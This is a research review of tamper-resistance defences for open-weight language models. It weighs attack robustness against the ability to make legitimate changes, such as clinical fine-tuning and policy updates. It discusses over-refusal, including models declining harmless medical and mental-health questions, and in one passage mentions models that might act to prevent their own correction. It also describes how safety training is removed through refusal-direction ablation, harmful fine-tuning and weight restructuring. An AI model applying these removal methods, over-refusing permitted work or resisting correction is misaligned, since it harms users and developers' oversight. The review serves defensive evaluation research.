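# Measuring attack robustness and benign modifiability of safety training together

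## Why measure resistance to attack and openness to change together?

Safety training trains a language model to decline harmful requests and follow its developer's safety rules. It happens after the model has learned to predict text from an enormous body of writing, and it adjusts the same parameters (the billions of numbers, also called weights, that determine the model's output) as the earlier training. Further training can adjust them again and undo the safety training, so researchers have proposed dozens of defences to make it harder to remove. They usually test a defence by attacking the model and counting how many harmful requests it still refuses. But people also change models for good reasons. A hospital may train a model to handle its paperwork, or a developer may relax a rule that was too strict. A defence that stops attackers may also prevent these changes, and researchers can't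 tell whether it does by counting refusals after an attack.

### How a model comes to refuse

Models learn to refuse from examples. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains the model on prompts paired with the responses it should give, which makes those responses more probable. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, paired 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 4,700 harmless prompts with helpful answers. They chose 200 of the harmless prompts because they resembled harmful ones, so that the model would not learn to refuse every prompt containing an alarming word. Many developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model writes its own responses and the training rewards those that people prefer. Neither method specifies how the model should compute a refusal internally.

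The examples also don't mark the boundary exactly. Models decline some harmless requests that look like harmful ones, a mistake called over-refusal. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) traces part of the mistake to the training itself. In three models, 82% to 89% of the training signal from harmful prompts, by the paper's measure, fell within a limited set of directions linked to refusal. For 70% to 84% of the harmless prompts the models wrongly refused, that signal met a condition sufficient to pull the prompt toward refusal too. The predicted pulls correlated only weakly with the measured ones (rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.37), so this is probably one of several causes.

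### The refusal direction

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers called an activation, often several thousand long. Such a list is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) set out a simple way to find refusal in that space. Run the model on a set $H$ of harmful prompts and a set $B$ of harmless ones, average the activations over each set, and subtract:

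$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h_\ell(x)$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for prompt $x$, read at a fixed token after the instruction. The result $r_\ell$ is the refusal direction, and the method is called difference-in-means. Each combination of layer and token position gives a candidate direction, and the researcher keeps the one that works best on held-out prompts.

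A separate test, ablation, checks whether the direction affects refusal. The researcher removes the part of each activation that lies along the direction and checks whether the model stops refusing. If $\hat r$ is the chosen direction scaled to length one, an activation $h$ becomes $h' = h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) ran this test on two small open models in *Risk and Refusal*. Removing the direction cut the share of harmful requests refused from 95% to 12% for Phi-4-mini and from 87% to 2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Removing a random direction instead left the rates at 94% and 89%.

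Refusal in those two models is concentrated, meaning that removing one feature switches most of it off. Refusal is distributed when several features carry it and each can still cause a refusal after the others are gone. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical, 0 unrelated). Yet adding any one of them to the activations had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. Having many refusal features doesn't protect a model if removing one still switches off most refusals. Coalson and Hong call such models fail-open, and train distributed refusal by making a model relearn to refuse while they suppress the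 directions they have already found.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Developers could therefore, in principle, change what a model refuses without changing what it recognises as harmful.

### Open weights and four kinds of change

Ablation requires access to a model's internals, which everyone has for an open-weight model because its developer publishes the parameters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the consequences. Users can switch off any filter that sits outside the model. They can also retrain the model however they like, and people have already produced thousands of text models retrained specifically to disable safeguards. The developer cannot recall a release. After outside testers found that an April 2025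 update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, but the concern is the few who are determined to do it.

Suppose a hospital downloads a defended model to build an assistant for its clinicians. A defended model is one whose developer has used extra training or weight edits to make its safety training harder to remove. The assistant must learn a new set of codes for recording diagnoses. It must keep refusing to help anyone poison someone, but it must stop refusing to tell clinicians how much of a drug is an overdose, since doctors need to know this to treat patients who have taken one.

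Four kinds of change are relevant to this assistant. Someone planning a poisoning could ablate the refusal direction, which requires no training, or could train the model further on harmful prompts with compliant answers, which is harmful fine-tuning. The hospital would train it further on clinical notes labelled with the new codes. This is benign fine-tuning, because it has a legitimate purpose and the data contains no harmful content. Benign fine-tuning can still erode refusals by accident, so *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests open-weight models against both benign and malicious fine-tuning. To get the clinicians' overdose questions answered, the developer would have to make a policy update, which is a deliberate change to what the model should refuse or allow.

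Refusals of this kind occur in medicine, but their frequency varies widely. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations. Eighteen models refused none, while Claude Opus 5 refused ten, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and clinicians' requests about patient care. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* cites results from 250 neurosurgery board questions with images, of which one model declined 102 and another attempted all. It also notes that audits of medical models have mostly looked for the opposite fault, excessive permissiveness.

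A hospital could try to avoid the problem by keeping its rules in ordinary software. *Aletheia* (2026), a diagnostic assistant for clinics with few resources, does roughly this. A program screens the clinician's text before it reaches the model and rejects five classes of request, including those about lethal doses. Retraining or replacing the model leaves the screen unchanged. This works well for a hospital that controls its own machines, but it doesn't stop a poisoner who downloads the weights and never installs the screen. Outside software can also only add refusals, so it can't supply an answer when the model itself declines an overdose question.

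### The dilemma

If nobody can train away a model's refusals, its developer may also be unable to remove a mistaken one. With the overdose rule, for example, an attacker and the developer would both train the model on a question about a lethal quantity followed by an answer. The wording might even be the same, so that only the asker's role and purpose distinguish the two examples.

The two kinds of refusal also share a mechanism inside the model. Goel and colleagues built their refusal direction from general harmful prompts, excluding any about suicide or self-harm. They then gave the models posts by people disclosing suicidal thoughts, who need a reply rather than a refusal. The direction predicted which posts Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B would refuse to answer. In samples chosen to contain many refusals, ablating the direction cut Llama's refusal rate from between 30% and 39% to under 1%.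 A defence that protected this direction would presumably also have preserved these mistaken refusals.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found a looser connection in the same Llama model. They studied mistaken refusals of harmless tasks on sensitive text, such as translating an alarming sentence. The direction behind these refusals varied from task to task and overlapped only partly with the direction behind warranted refusals (a cosine similarity of 0.41). Ablating the direction behind warranted refusals removed more warranted refusals than mistaken ones. Mistaken refusals therefore seem to differ in how much they depend on the shared direction, which is mildly encouraging for defences that freeze refusal selectively but counts against those that freeze all of it.

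Some researchers accept making harmless fine-tuning harder in order to resist attacks. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, replace blocks inside a model with deeper networks that compute nearly the same outputs but take far more memory to train. They acknowledge that this burdens harmless users too, since it affects every kind of fine-tuning. But an attacker cannot avoid the extra memory use by picking a different harmful dataset, and everyone can still run the model, inspect it and move it between machines. The argument for this trade-off is strongest for released models, because a release is permanent. A clinician who gets no answer about an overdose can open a reference book, but no later patch can undo the help a released model gives a poisoner.

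On the opposing view, correctability, meaning how readily legitimate training changes the safety behaviour itself, is a safety property in its own right. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, starts from the premise that training is imperfect. A model may turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views, so people must be able to find and correct them. Anthropic also expects to revise the document, and says that parts of it may later look deeply wrong. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* similarly argues that developers should not expect to get a model's goals exactly right on the first attempt, so even the optimistic path consists of repeated repairs. These texts, like the blog post *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, are mainly concerned with a model that would itself act to prevent correction. A hardened model only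 responds poorly to training, but its errors still go uncorrected.

A model can need to resist attack and accept correction at the same time. *Corrigibility's Desirability Is Timing-Sensitive* responds to a complaint that safety researchers object both when a model's safety training is easy to remove and when a model tries to preserve its values. The post argues that these are separate dangers that matter at different times: a powerful model should accept correction while its developers keep it in a secure setting, and the ease of removing safeguards matters once malicious people can get access to the model. This distinction is sensible, but it doesn't cover the hospital's assistant, which still needs correcting after its developer has released it. Published weights also give the hospital, the developer and the poisoner the same access, so a defence cannot favour one of them unless the developer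 holds something back.

### Utility, retention, learnability and correctability

Reports of a new defence often say that it preserves the model's usefulness, which can mean several things. Utility is the model's score on general capability tests, without any new training. For the hospital, this is how well the assistant answers medical questions on the day it is downloaded. Learnability is how well and how fast the model learns a new harmless task compared with its undefended version. The hospital would measure this by the assistant's accuracy on the new codes after a fixed amount of training.

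A model can keep its utility but learn much less from fine-tuning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) set out to build such a model in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*. They trained only 70% of a model's parameters, then published the whole model without revealing which ones they had trained. Users without the secret list of trained parameters also change the untrained ones when they fine-tune, so the model learns less. On a test of whether a passage answers a question, full fine-tuning raised the ordinary model's score from 50.6% to 79.4%, but the protected model's only from 50.7% to 63.8%. Both starting scores are about what guessing would achieve, so this test is weak evidence that the defence preserves utility. Giving trusted users the list recovered part of the lost learning.

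Retention is how much of the safety behaviour remains after benign fine-tuning, for example whether the assistant still refuses the poisoner after training on the codes. High retention is a good result only if the model also learned the codes, because a model that learned nothing would keep its refusals too. Correctability is how easily refusals that ought to change can be changed. The hospital would measure how much training on the revised rule the assistant needs before it answers clinicians' overdose questions, and would check that it still refuses requests for help with a poisoning. Learnability and correctability together make up benign modifiability, which is how readily a model takes on legitimate changes.

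A fall in refusals alone is a poor measure of correctability. When Goel and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in Phi-4-mini, it refused distressed Reddit users less often, but the share of replies with at least one fault on their risk checklist rose from 45% to 71%. Adding a response protocol written with clinicians to the prompt, along with labels describing each post, cut refusals from 35% to 2% and faulty replies to 3%. Some policy updates may therefore need no training. On a second collection of posts, however, where the prompt included the protocol without labels, refusals fell only from 37.4% to 18.5%.

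### Three models with one attack score

Attack robustness is how well refusals survive deliberate attempts to remove them at a stated attack budget. The budget is the data, training steps and search over settings that an evaluation allows the attacker. This example uses invented figures to compare three defended versions of the hospital's model with the undefended original.

| Measure | Undefended | Model A | Model B | Model C |
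|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison requests refused after harmful fine-tuning (attack robustness) | 5% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Score on a general medical test (utility) | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Poison requests refused after training on the codes (retention) | 60% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the new codes after that training (learnability) | 90% | 88% | 88% | 15% |
| Clinicians' overdose questions answered after the policy update (correctability) | 95% | 92% | 10% | 10% |

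An evaluator who runs only the attack gets the same 90% refusal rate for all three models. Refusals can survive harmful fine-tuning because the defence counters that particular training, as in Model A, or because no training within the budget changes the model much, as in Model C. Measuring utility as well does not distinguish these cases, since it involves no training, and retention makes Model C look better than it is, for the reason already given. Sakamoto and colleagues' lock is a real but milder case of what Model C illustrates, since it makes all learning harder without ruling it out.

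Fragile models can score well on attack evaluations. Hossain and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model keeps most of its general ability afterwards, which is reasonable because a model without that ability is of little use to a poisoner. But a model that lost its general ability under any further training would pass this test easily, and it would also lose that ability when the hospital trained it.

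Model B learns the codes almost as well as the original, so an evaluator who tested only the attack and a benign task would mistake it for Model A. The difference appears only when someone trains it on the revised overdose rule. To tell all three models apart, an evaluator has to run both kinds of legitimate training on the defended and undefended models, using the same data and number of steps, and count poison refusals again after each. The evaluator also has to set thresholds for how close the defended model must come to the original to count as both protected and trainable.

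## When does a model count as both protected and trainable?

To call a model both protected and trainable, an evaluator must define both properties and have some idea of when one model can have both. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) proposed a definition that other researchers were still building on in 2026. Optimization theory, which studies how quickly training reduces a model's errors, helps explain when a model can meet that definition. In theory, a defence can slow an attack without making the hospital's diagnosis codes harder to learn, but the same defence can slow the revision of the overdose rule as much as it slows the attack.

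### The four immunization conditions

The definition assumes an attacker who trains a published model on a harmful dataset, $D_{\text{harmful}}$, for as many steps as the attacker's budget allows. Each step adjusts the parameters slightly. The defender decides what counts as harmful, chooses a score $f$ that measures it, and sets the highest acceptable score, $\phi$. Let $M_t$ be the undefended model after $t$ steps of training and $M^*_t$ the defended one. $M_0$ and $M^*_0$ are the models before any further training.

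Resistance is attack robustness with the budget counted in training steps. A model has strong resistance if no amount of harmful training makes it harmful:

$$f(M^*_t, D_{\text{harmful}}) \le \phi \quad \text{for every } t$$

With weak resistance the model does become harmful eventually, and the defender tries to make this take as many steps as possible:

$$\text{maximise } t \ \text{ such that } \ f(M^*_t, D_{\text{harmful}}) \le \phi$$

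Stability corresponds to utility. On a reference set of harmless tasks, $D_{\text{ref}}$, the defended model should perform about as well as the original before any further training, by some measure $g$:

$$g(M^*_0, D_{\text{ref}}) \approx g(M_0, D_{\text{ref}})$$

Generalization means resistance to harmful data that the defender did not have. If the defender builds the defence from one part of the harmful data, $D_{\text{harm}}$, the model must also resist training on a separate part, $D'_{\text{harm}}$:

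$$f(M^*_t, D'_{\text{harm}}) \le \phi \quad \text{when the defender used only } D_{\text{harm}}$$

In a narrow test, the attacker uses new examples of the harm that the defence was built to resist. A broader test uses a different kind of harm. For example, the defence might be built from toxic text and the attack from answers to dangerous questions. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) raises the concern that the attacker's methods may also differ from those the defence was built to resist, since defenders usually train against a simulated attacker.

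Trainability is learnability. On a harmless dataset $D_{\text{ok}}$, the defended model should reach about the same performance as the undefended one in about the same number of steps:

$$\min g(M^*_{t_1}, D_{\text{ok}}) \approx \min g(M_{t_2}, D_{\text{ok}}) \quad \text{with } |t_1 - t_2| \le \epsilon$$

The minimum makes sense if $g$ is an error here, so that lower is better. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues advise testing on tasks the model does badly before training, because it has little to learn from a task it can already do.

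None of the four conditions covers retention. A model could learn $D_{\text{ok}}$ perfectly, lose all its refusals in the process and still satisfy all four. The conditions also don't cover correctability, and resistance and trainability can conflict when the defender changes the policy. $D_{\text{ok}}$ can be any harmless dataset, so a policy update such as the revised overdose rule moves examples from $D_{\text{harmful}}$ to $D_{\text{ok}}$. Stronger resistance to the old $D_{\text{harmful}}$ then makes the model less trainable on the examples that moved. Broad generalization makes this worse, because it extends resistance to examples that the defender never saw and may later want to allow.

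### Should trainability be optional?

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues require the first three conditions but make trainability optional, because a model without it is still protected. In their summary for the forum LessWrong, also titled *immunization against harmful fine tuning attacks*, they add that requiring trainability might rule out some promising methods. This works as a definition of protection.

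A defence can score well on resistance even when the model it produces is fragile. In a small demonstration, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues immunized a Llama 2 chat model, then trained it on 300 harmful questions with harmful answers. GPT-4 rated its replies to 80 other harmful questions from 1 (harmless) to 5. After 75 steps the rating was 1.22, the same as for the original model before any attack. The immunized model had also kept its performance on ordinary web text. But it could not learn the harmless task of turning sentences about video games into structured records, and by step 75 of the attack its sample answer was a string of disconnected words. Of the definition's four conditions, only trainability would have exposed this fragility.

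A stronger defence has the same gap. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduced SpecDef, which rewrites a model's weights so that its outputs stay the same but training becomes unstable. It changed scores on general tests by at most one point. When SpecDef was strong enough, further training made the model's predictions collapse, which the paper counts as a successful defence. The paper acknowledges that SpecDef prevents training on any data, including harmless data.

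Trainability also supports resistance indirectly. If harmless users can't train a defended model, they have a reason to remove the defence and share the undefended model, which a poisoner can then download. Some people want a model without safeguards for harmless reasons, and Rosati, Wehner and colleagues note that such models have uses in fiction and role-play. The LessWrong summary therefore recommends that benchmarks feature trainability prominently, even though the definition leaves it optional. This compromise is reasonable because a developer may decide to give up trainability for a sufficiently dangerous model, but an evaluator should still measure how much was lost.

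### Slowing one task and not another

In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked when a defence can slow only harmful training. They studied a simple case in which the user freezes most of the model and trains only a final linear layer. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures the model's error on the training examples. In gradient descent, each step changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, by an amount equal to the slope of the loss (the gradient) times a chosen step size.

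The loss can be pictured as a valley that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. The step size has to be small enough for the steepest direction, or training overshoots and the loss grows. With steps that small, progress in the shallow directions is slow. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, describes this curvature. If $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are its largest and smallest singular values (here, the curvatures in the steepest and shallowest directions), the condition number is

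$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

A task with a large $\kappa$ is ill-conditioned. For a loss shaped like a single bowl, and a suitable fixed step size, the weights $w_t$ after $t$ steps approach the best weights $w^*$ at least this fast:

$$\lVert w_t - w^* \rVert^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \lVert w_0 - w^* \rVert^2$$

After 50 steps, at most 0.5% of the initial squared distance remains if $\kappa = 10$, but as much as 95% could remain if $\kappa = 1{,}000$. Zheng and colleagues therefore call a model immunized if its frozen layers make $\kappa$ much larger for the harmful task than it would be on the raw inputs, do not increase it for other tasks, and preserve performance on the original task.

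They tested this on house-price data, using sale-price prediction as the harmful task and lot-area prediction as the permitted one. When they trained the model only to raise $\kappa$ for the harmful task, it rose 90-fold, but $\kappa$ for the permitted task also rose 72-fold. When they also trained the model to keep the permitted task well-conditioned, the harmful $\kappa$ rose 19-fold and the permitted one fell to about a twentieth of its starting value. Selectivity therefore has to be an explicit aim of the defence. The defence can also reduce a larger model's accuracy on its original task. When they immunized two image classifiers against learning to recognise types of car, one lost about six points of accuracy and the other gained one.

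Selectivity also depends on how much the tasks differ. Zheng and colleagues show that no choice of frozen layers can make one task as hard as possible and the other as easy as possible if the inputs for both tasks vary most along the same directions, in the same order.

### A worked example

A quadratic loss is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose each coordinate $i$ of the model has an error $e_i$, its distance from the value that training is aiming for, and a curvature $\lambda_i$:

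$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i e_i^2$$

With step size $1/\sigma_{\max}$, each gradient descent step multiplies the error $e_i$ by $1 - \lambda_i/\sigma_{\max}$. How fast the error shrinks therefore depends only on the ratio $\lambda_i/\sigma_{\max}$, which is the coordinate's relative curvature.

A simplified version of the hospital's assistant has three coordinates. The refusal coordinate controls whether it answers questions about lethal doses, and the coding coordinate controls how it assigns diagnosis codes. Every task also involves a third, steep coordinate with curvature 1, which fixes the step size. In the undefended model, the refusal and coding coordinates both have relative curvature 0.1. The defence lowers the refusal coordinate's relative curvature to 0.001 and leaves the coding coordinate's unchanged, so $\kappa$ rises from 10 to 1,000 for the attack and stays at 10 for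 diagnosis coding.

| Training | Coordinate it must move | Error left after 50 steps, undefended | Error left after 50 steps, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: answer the poisoner | Refusal | 0.5% | 95% |
| Benign task: learn the codes | Coding | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Policy update: answer the clinicians | Refusal | 0.5% | 95% |

These figures are $0.9^{50}$ and $0.999^{50}$. The attacker would need about 5,300 steps to get as far as 50 steps took them before, which is useful weak resistance. The hospital still learns its codes as fast as before. But the developer's policy update also has to move the refusal coordinate, and it is slowed as much as the attack because the slowdown doesn't depend on the purpose of the training.

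SpecDef raises $\sigma_{\max}$, the other term in the ratio, which lowers the relative curvature of every other coordinate. Raising $\sigma_{\max}$ 100-fold in the undefended model would lower the relative curvature of both the refusal and the coding coordinates from 0.1 to 0.001, so the codes would become as hard to learn as the attack.

### Why a large condition number is not enough

The convergence bound limits how slow training can be, but training may go much faster. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out that a large $\kappa$ is therefore necessary for slow learning but not sufficient. In the example, if everything the attacker needs to change lies along the steep coordinate, a single step removes the whole error, even though $\kappa$ is 1,000 and the bound would allow 95% of the squared distance to remain after 50 steps.

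The size of the gradient distinguishes the two cases. An attacker who starts on a steep slope has a large gradient to follow, and one who starts on a plateau has almost none. Nguyen and colleagues derive a lower limit on how much harmful loss must remain. For $\kappa$ above 2 and a range of step sizes that includes $1/\sigma_{\max}$, it has the form

$$L_t - L^* \ \ge\ \left(1-\tfrac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{3t}(L_0 - L^*) \;-\; c\sum_{i<t}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{3(t-1-i)} \lVert \nabla L_i \rVert^2$$

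Here $L_t$ is the loss after $t$ steps, $L^*$ the lowest possible loss, $\nabla L_i$ the gradient at step $i$, and $c$ a positive number that depends on the step size and $\kappa$. A large $\kappa$ keeps the first term high. Large gradients make the second term large, which can push the limit below zero, where it guarantees nothing. A defender who wants a guarantee must therefore raise $\kappa$ and keep the harmful gradients small, as the paper's method, BECON, aims to do.

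A model can have a small gradient on the harmful task and still be far from learning it. In the quadratic, with the same amount of loss left to remove, the gradient at relative curvature 0.001 is a tenth of the gradient at 0.1, so gradient descent has less slope to follow.

### Learnability without correctability

The defended model in the table passes any trainability test that uses the codes, but keeps 95% of the error that the policy update was meant to remove. So a model can be trainable on unrelated tasks without being correctable. One counterexample establishes this, though it doesn't show how often real defences behave this way.

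The setting studied by Zheng and colleagues supports a stronger conclusion, which they do not draw themselves because they compare the harmful task only with the model's original one. For a linear layer trained on squared error, the Hessian depends on the inputs and the frozen layers:

$$H = \theta^\top X^\top X\,\theta$$

where $X$ holds the training inputs and $\theta$ represents the frozen layers. The target answers do not appear. If the attacker and the developer train on the same overdose questions, their Hessians are identical, whatever answers each wants. Their condition numbers are then identical too, and no choice of frozen layers can separate them.

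In practice the developer would probably use somewhat different questions, such as ones that mention a patient and a ward. Part of the update might then lie along a coordinate that the defence didn't affect, and the model would learn that part quickly. But a poisoner can train on the same questions and then pose as a clinician. Leaving that coordinate trainable is safer than having no defence only if training along it produces clinical answers without also producing help with a poisoning.

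Language models also differ from the linear case because each token of an answer becomes input for predicting the next, so answers affect the curvature as well as the gradient. This could matter for policy updates that make a model stricter. Training it to refuse more questions about lethal doses uses the attacker's questions but the opposite answers. The linear theory implies that a large $\kappa$ would slow this training too, whereas a plateau built around harmful answers might not. An evaluator should therefore test updates that add refusals as well as ones that remove them.

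According to the LessWrong summary, the techniques developers use to align a model work equally well for misaligning it. The summary describes a search for methods without this symmetry, so that models stay adaptable for harmless purposes. The quadratic suggests that such methods could treat two tasks differently when the tasks need different changes to the model, but not when an attacker and a developer need the same change.

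### What the quadratic leaves out

In a real network, each task changes many parameters rather than a single coordinate, and the changes overlap. A defence could therefore slow learning of the diagnosis codes somewhat, and slow the policy update less than it slows the attack. The curvature also changes during training, and a model that starts on a plateau may leave it. Nguyen and colleagues assume a loss shaped like a single bowl and gradient descent on the whole dataset at every step. Neither assumption holds for large language models, because their losses have many minima and developers train them on small random batches.

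Better optimizers can also recover some of the lost speed. With momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, the number of steps grows roughly with the square root of $\kappa$, so the hundredfold slowdown in the example would shrink to about tenfold. Adam adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, so it could remove most of the slowdown if the refusal coordinate were a single parameter. In a real network, the shallow directions usually mix many parameters, so Adam helps less.

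Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested their own defence, SpecDef, at different strengths. Mild versions sometimes made training faster, because adaptive optimizers could exploit the larger gradients. Strong versions made training collapse even with three optimizers designed to account for curvature. Earlier defences were much easier to undo with those optimizers. An evaluation that uses only one optimizer can therefore overstate both how well a model resists attack and how hard a policy update would be for a developer who chose a better optimizer.

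### Limits on defences that slow training

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also prove a limit on any defence of this kind. They consider three ways to slow training: leaving the model in a poor minimum that it can't escape, moving its weights far from the harmful solution, and increasing the curvature of the loss. They argue that only the last gives the defender much control, and prove that unlimited control over curvature has to come from the model's weight matrices. An attacker who understands the defence can restructure those matrices to restore fast training, and the computation this takes grows linearly with the size of the model.

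The proof assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the network's other components don't amplify signals too strongly. The main theorems cover simple feed-forward networks, with extensions to other common designs under further technical conditions. In a test on a model of 360 million parameters, making the defence 100 times stronger raised the expansion the attacker needed from about fourfold to about tenfold. This trend favours the attacker, because the expansion needed grows much more slowly than the strength of the defence. The evidence is thinner at larger scale, because limited computing power allowed a test of only one defended layer on an 8-billion-parameter model.

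Some researchers still try to make harmful training settle in a poor minimum. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* argues that protection based on condition numbers may not last, and its method instead shapes the loss to create such traps. It reports more resistance than methods that rely on curvature alone. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues object that such minima are rare, hard to find and can be escaped by adding noise to training. The two positions are compatible if traps stop ordinary fine-tuning but not an attacker who expects them. A trap would also stop a policy update that followed the same path.

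The limit matters for legitimate users too. If a poisoner can restore fast training, so can the hospital, although it would have to accept a larger model and might lose the protection. If the developer kept the undefended weights, it can more easily update those and apply the defence again, but this doesn't help a hospital that needs to make the correction itself.

Slowing training is still useful where nobody is attacking, for example to stop a hospital from accidentally eroding a model's refusals. For protection against determined attackers, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues recommend other approaches, including encryption and hardware that verifies what is running on it. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues also mention cryptographic methods that prevent anyone from modifying the weights without authorization. Such a method could in principle allow the developer's policy update and block an identical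 update from an attacker, because it would depend on who holds the key rather than on the training data.

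## What do current tamper-resistance benchmarks measure?

Most published tests of tamper resistance measure how much harm a model produces after an attack. Few measure what the model can still learn, and developers do not run even the attack tests consistently. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. The most complete attempt at a standard procedure is TamperBench, a benchmark and software toolkit that Hossain and colleagues published at KDD 2026, a data-mining conference. It covers attacks thoroughly, but it includes benign fine-tuning only as a threat. Its score measures whether harmless training made a model more harmful, not whether the model learned anything from it.

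### How TamperBench scores a model

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released. They ran nine attacks on each model. Six fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and differ in the language and wording of the data and in how many parameters they adjust. Another leaves the weights unchanged and alters the model's internal representation of the prompt. The other two fine-tune the model on text from books, to imitate a user with no bad intentions.

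The harm measure was StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts with a scoring rubric. A language model grades each response from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and a compliant response scores higher if it is more specific and convincing. The utility measure was 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. Each question has up to ten options, so guessing scores about 0.10.

For nearly every pairing of a model with an attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings. Hossain and colleagues discarded any combination that cost the model more than 10% of its MMLU-Pro score, then kept the most harmful of the rest. Let $M_{a,s}$ be model $M$ after attack $a$ with settings $s$, let $H$ be its average StrongREJECT score and let $U$ be its MMLU-Pro score. The reported harm is

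$$H^*(M,a) = \max_{s}\; H(M_{a,s}) \quad \text{such that} \quad U(M_{a,s}) \ge 0.9\,U(M)$$

A model's worst-case harm is its largest $H^*$ across the nine attacks. Hossain and colleagues searched for the best settings for every attack except the one on internal representations, which they ran with one fixed group of settings because each run took seven to eight times as much computation. That attack did comparatively little damage to the larger models, but it might have done more with the same search as the others.

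The limit on lost utility excludes models that comply with every request but have little capability. Without the limit, the most harmful settings for one attack on Qwen3-8B cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. But $U(M)$ is the model's score just before the attack, so for a defended model it already reflects any damage from the defence. A defended model that starts at 0.18 needs to keep only 0.16. The rule is imprecise for such weak models, because with 560 questions the standard error of a score of 0.18 is about 0.016, nearly as large as the drop the rule allows.

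### What TamperBench found

All 21 models failed, with worst-case harm above 0.74. For undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. Hossain and colleagues also ran smaller searches on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. One harmful fine-tuning attack raised their scores to 0.86 and 0.93, so size gave no protection. Benign fine-tuning also did some damage, but less than the malicious attacks. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, harm averaged 0.35 after benign fine-tuning and 0.85 after the malicious attacks.

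A lower harm score can reflect worse answers rather than more surviving refusals. Under malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen base model had an average harm score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the two refused about equally often (12% and 10% of the time). The smaller model's answers were vaguer and less convincing. A defence that makes a model's answers worse will likewise lower its harm score, even if it preserves no refusals.

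The KDD version judges defences more harshly than an earlier abstract by Hossain and colleagues, which named Triplet as a leading defence. Triplet is apparently the method that the KDD version calls CRL, which trains a model's activations on harmful prompts to cluster together, so that the model can't tailor a detailed answer to each one. In the KDD version, CRL does no better than the undefended model under malicious attacks, where both average 0.85. It improves only the benign fine-tuning score, which falls from 0.35 to 0.26.

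Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three 8-billion-parameter models. They chose defences that a developer applies before release, because nobody can make users of an open-weight model apply one later. Four of the seven (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left average harm from malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended figure on two of the three models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from about 0.4 to below 0.1, which is no better than guessing, and average harm was still at least 0.70. TAR lowered average harm from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

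This is stronger evidence against the defences as published than against the ideas behind them. Hossain and colleagues mostly used the default settings from the original papers. CTRL's collapse also happened when they trained on the same mix of data without CTRL's procedure, so the data or training settings probably caused it. RSN-Tune is meant to protect refusals during benign fine-tuning, but it showed no benefit in their tests, even when they ran its inventors' code. They tested only defences that make a model refuse, not methods that keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

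### Benign fine-tuning as a threat

For the two benign attacks, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 1,350 examples from BookCorpus, a collection of books. They scored the results as they did for every other attack, with StrongREJECT and MMLU-Pro, and again reported the settings that produced the most harm. This measure of retention is pessimistic, because a hospital would choose the settings that worked best for teaching the model its diagnosis codes, and those might erode refusals less.

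It doesn't measure how well a model can learn. Hossain and colleagues did not test what the model had learned from the book text, or compare defended and undefended models on how well they learned to predict it. CRL's lower harm score after this training could mean that its refusals are harder to remove, or that it learned less from the books.

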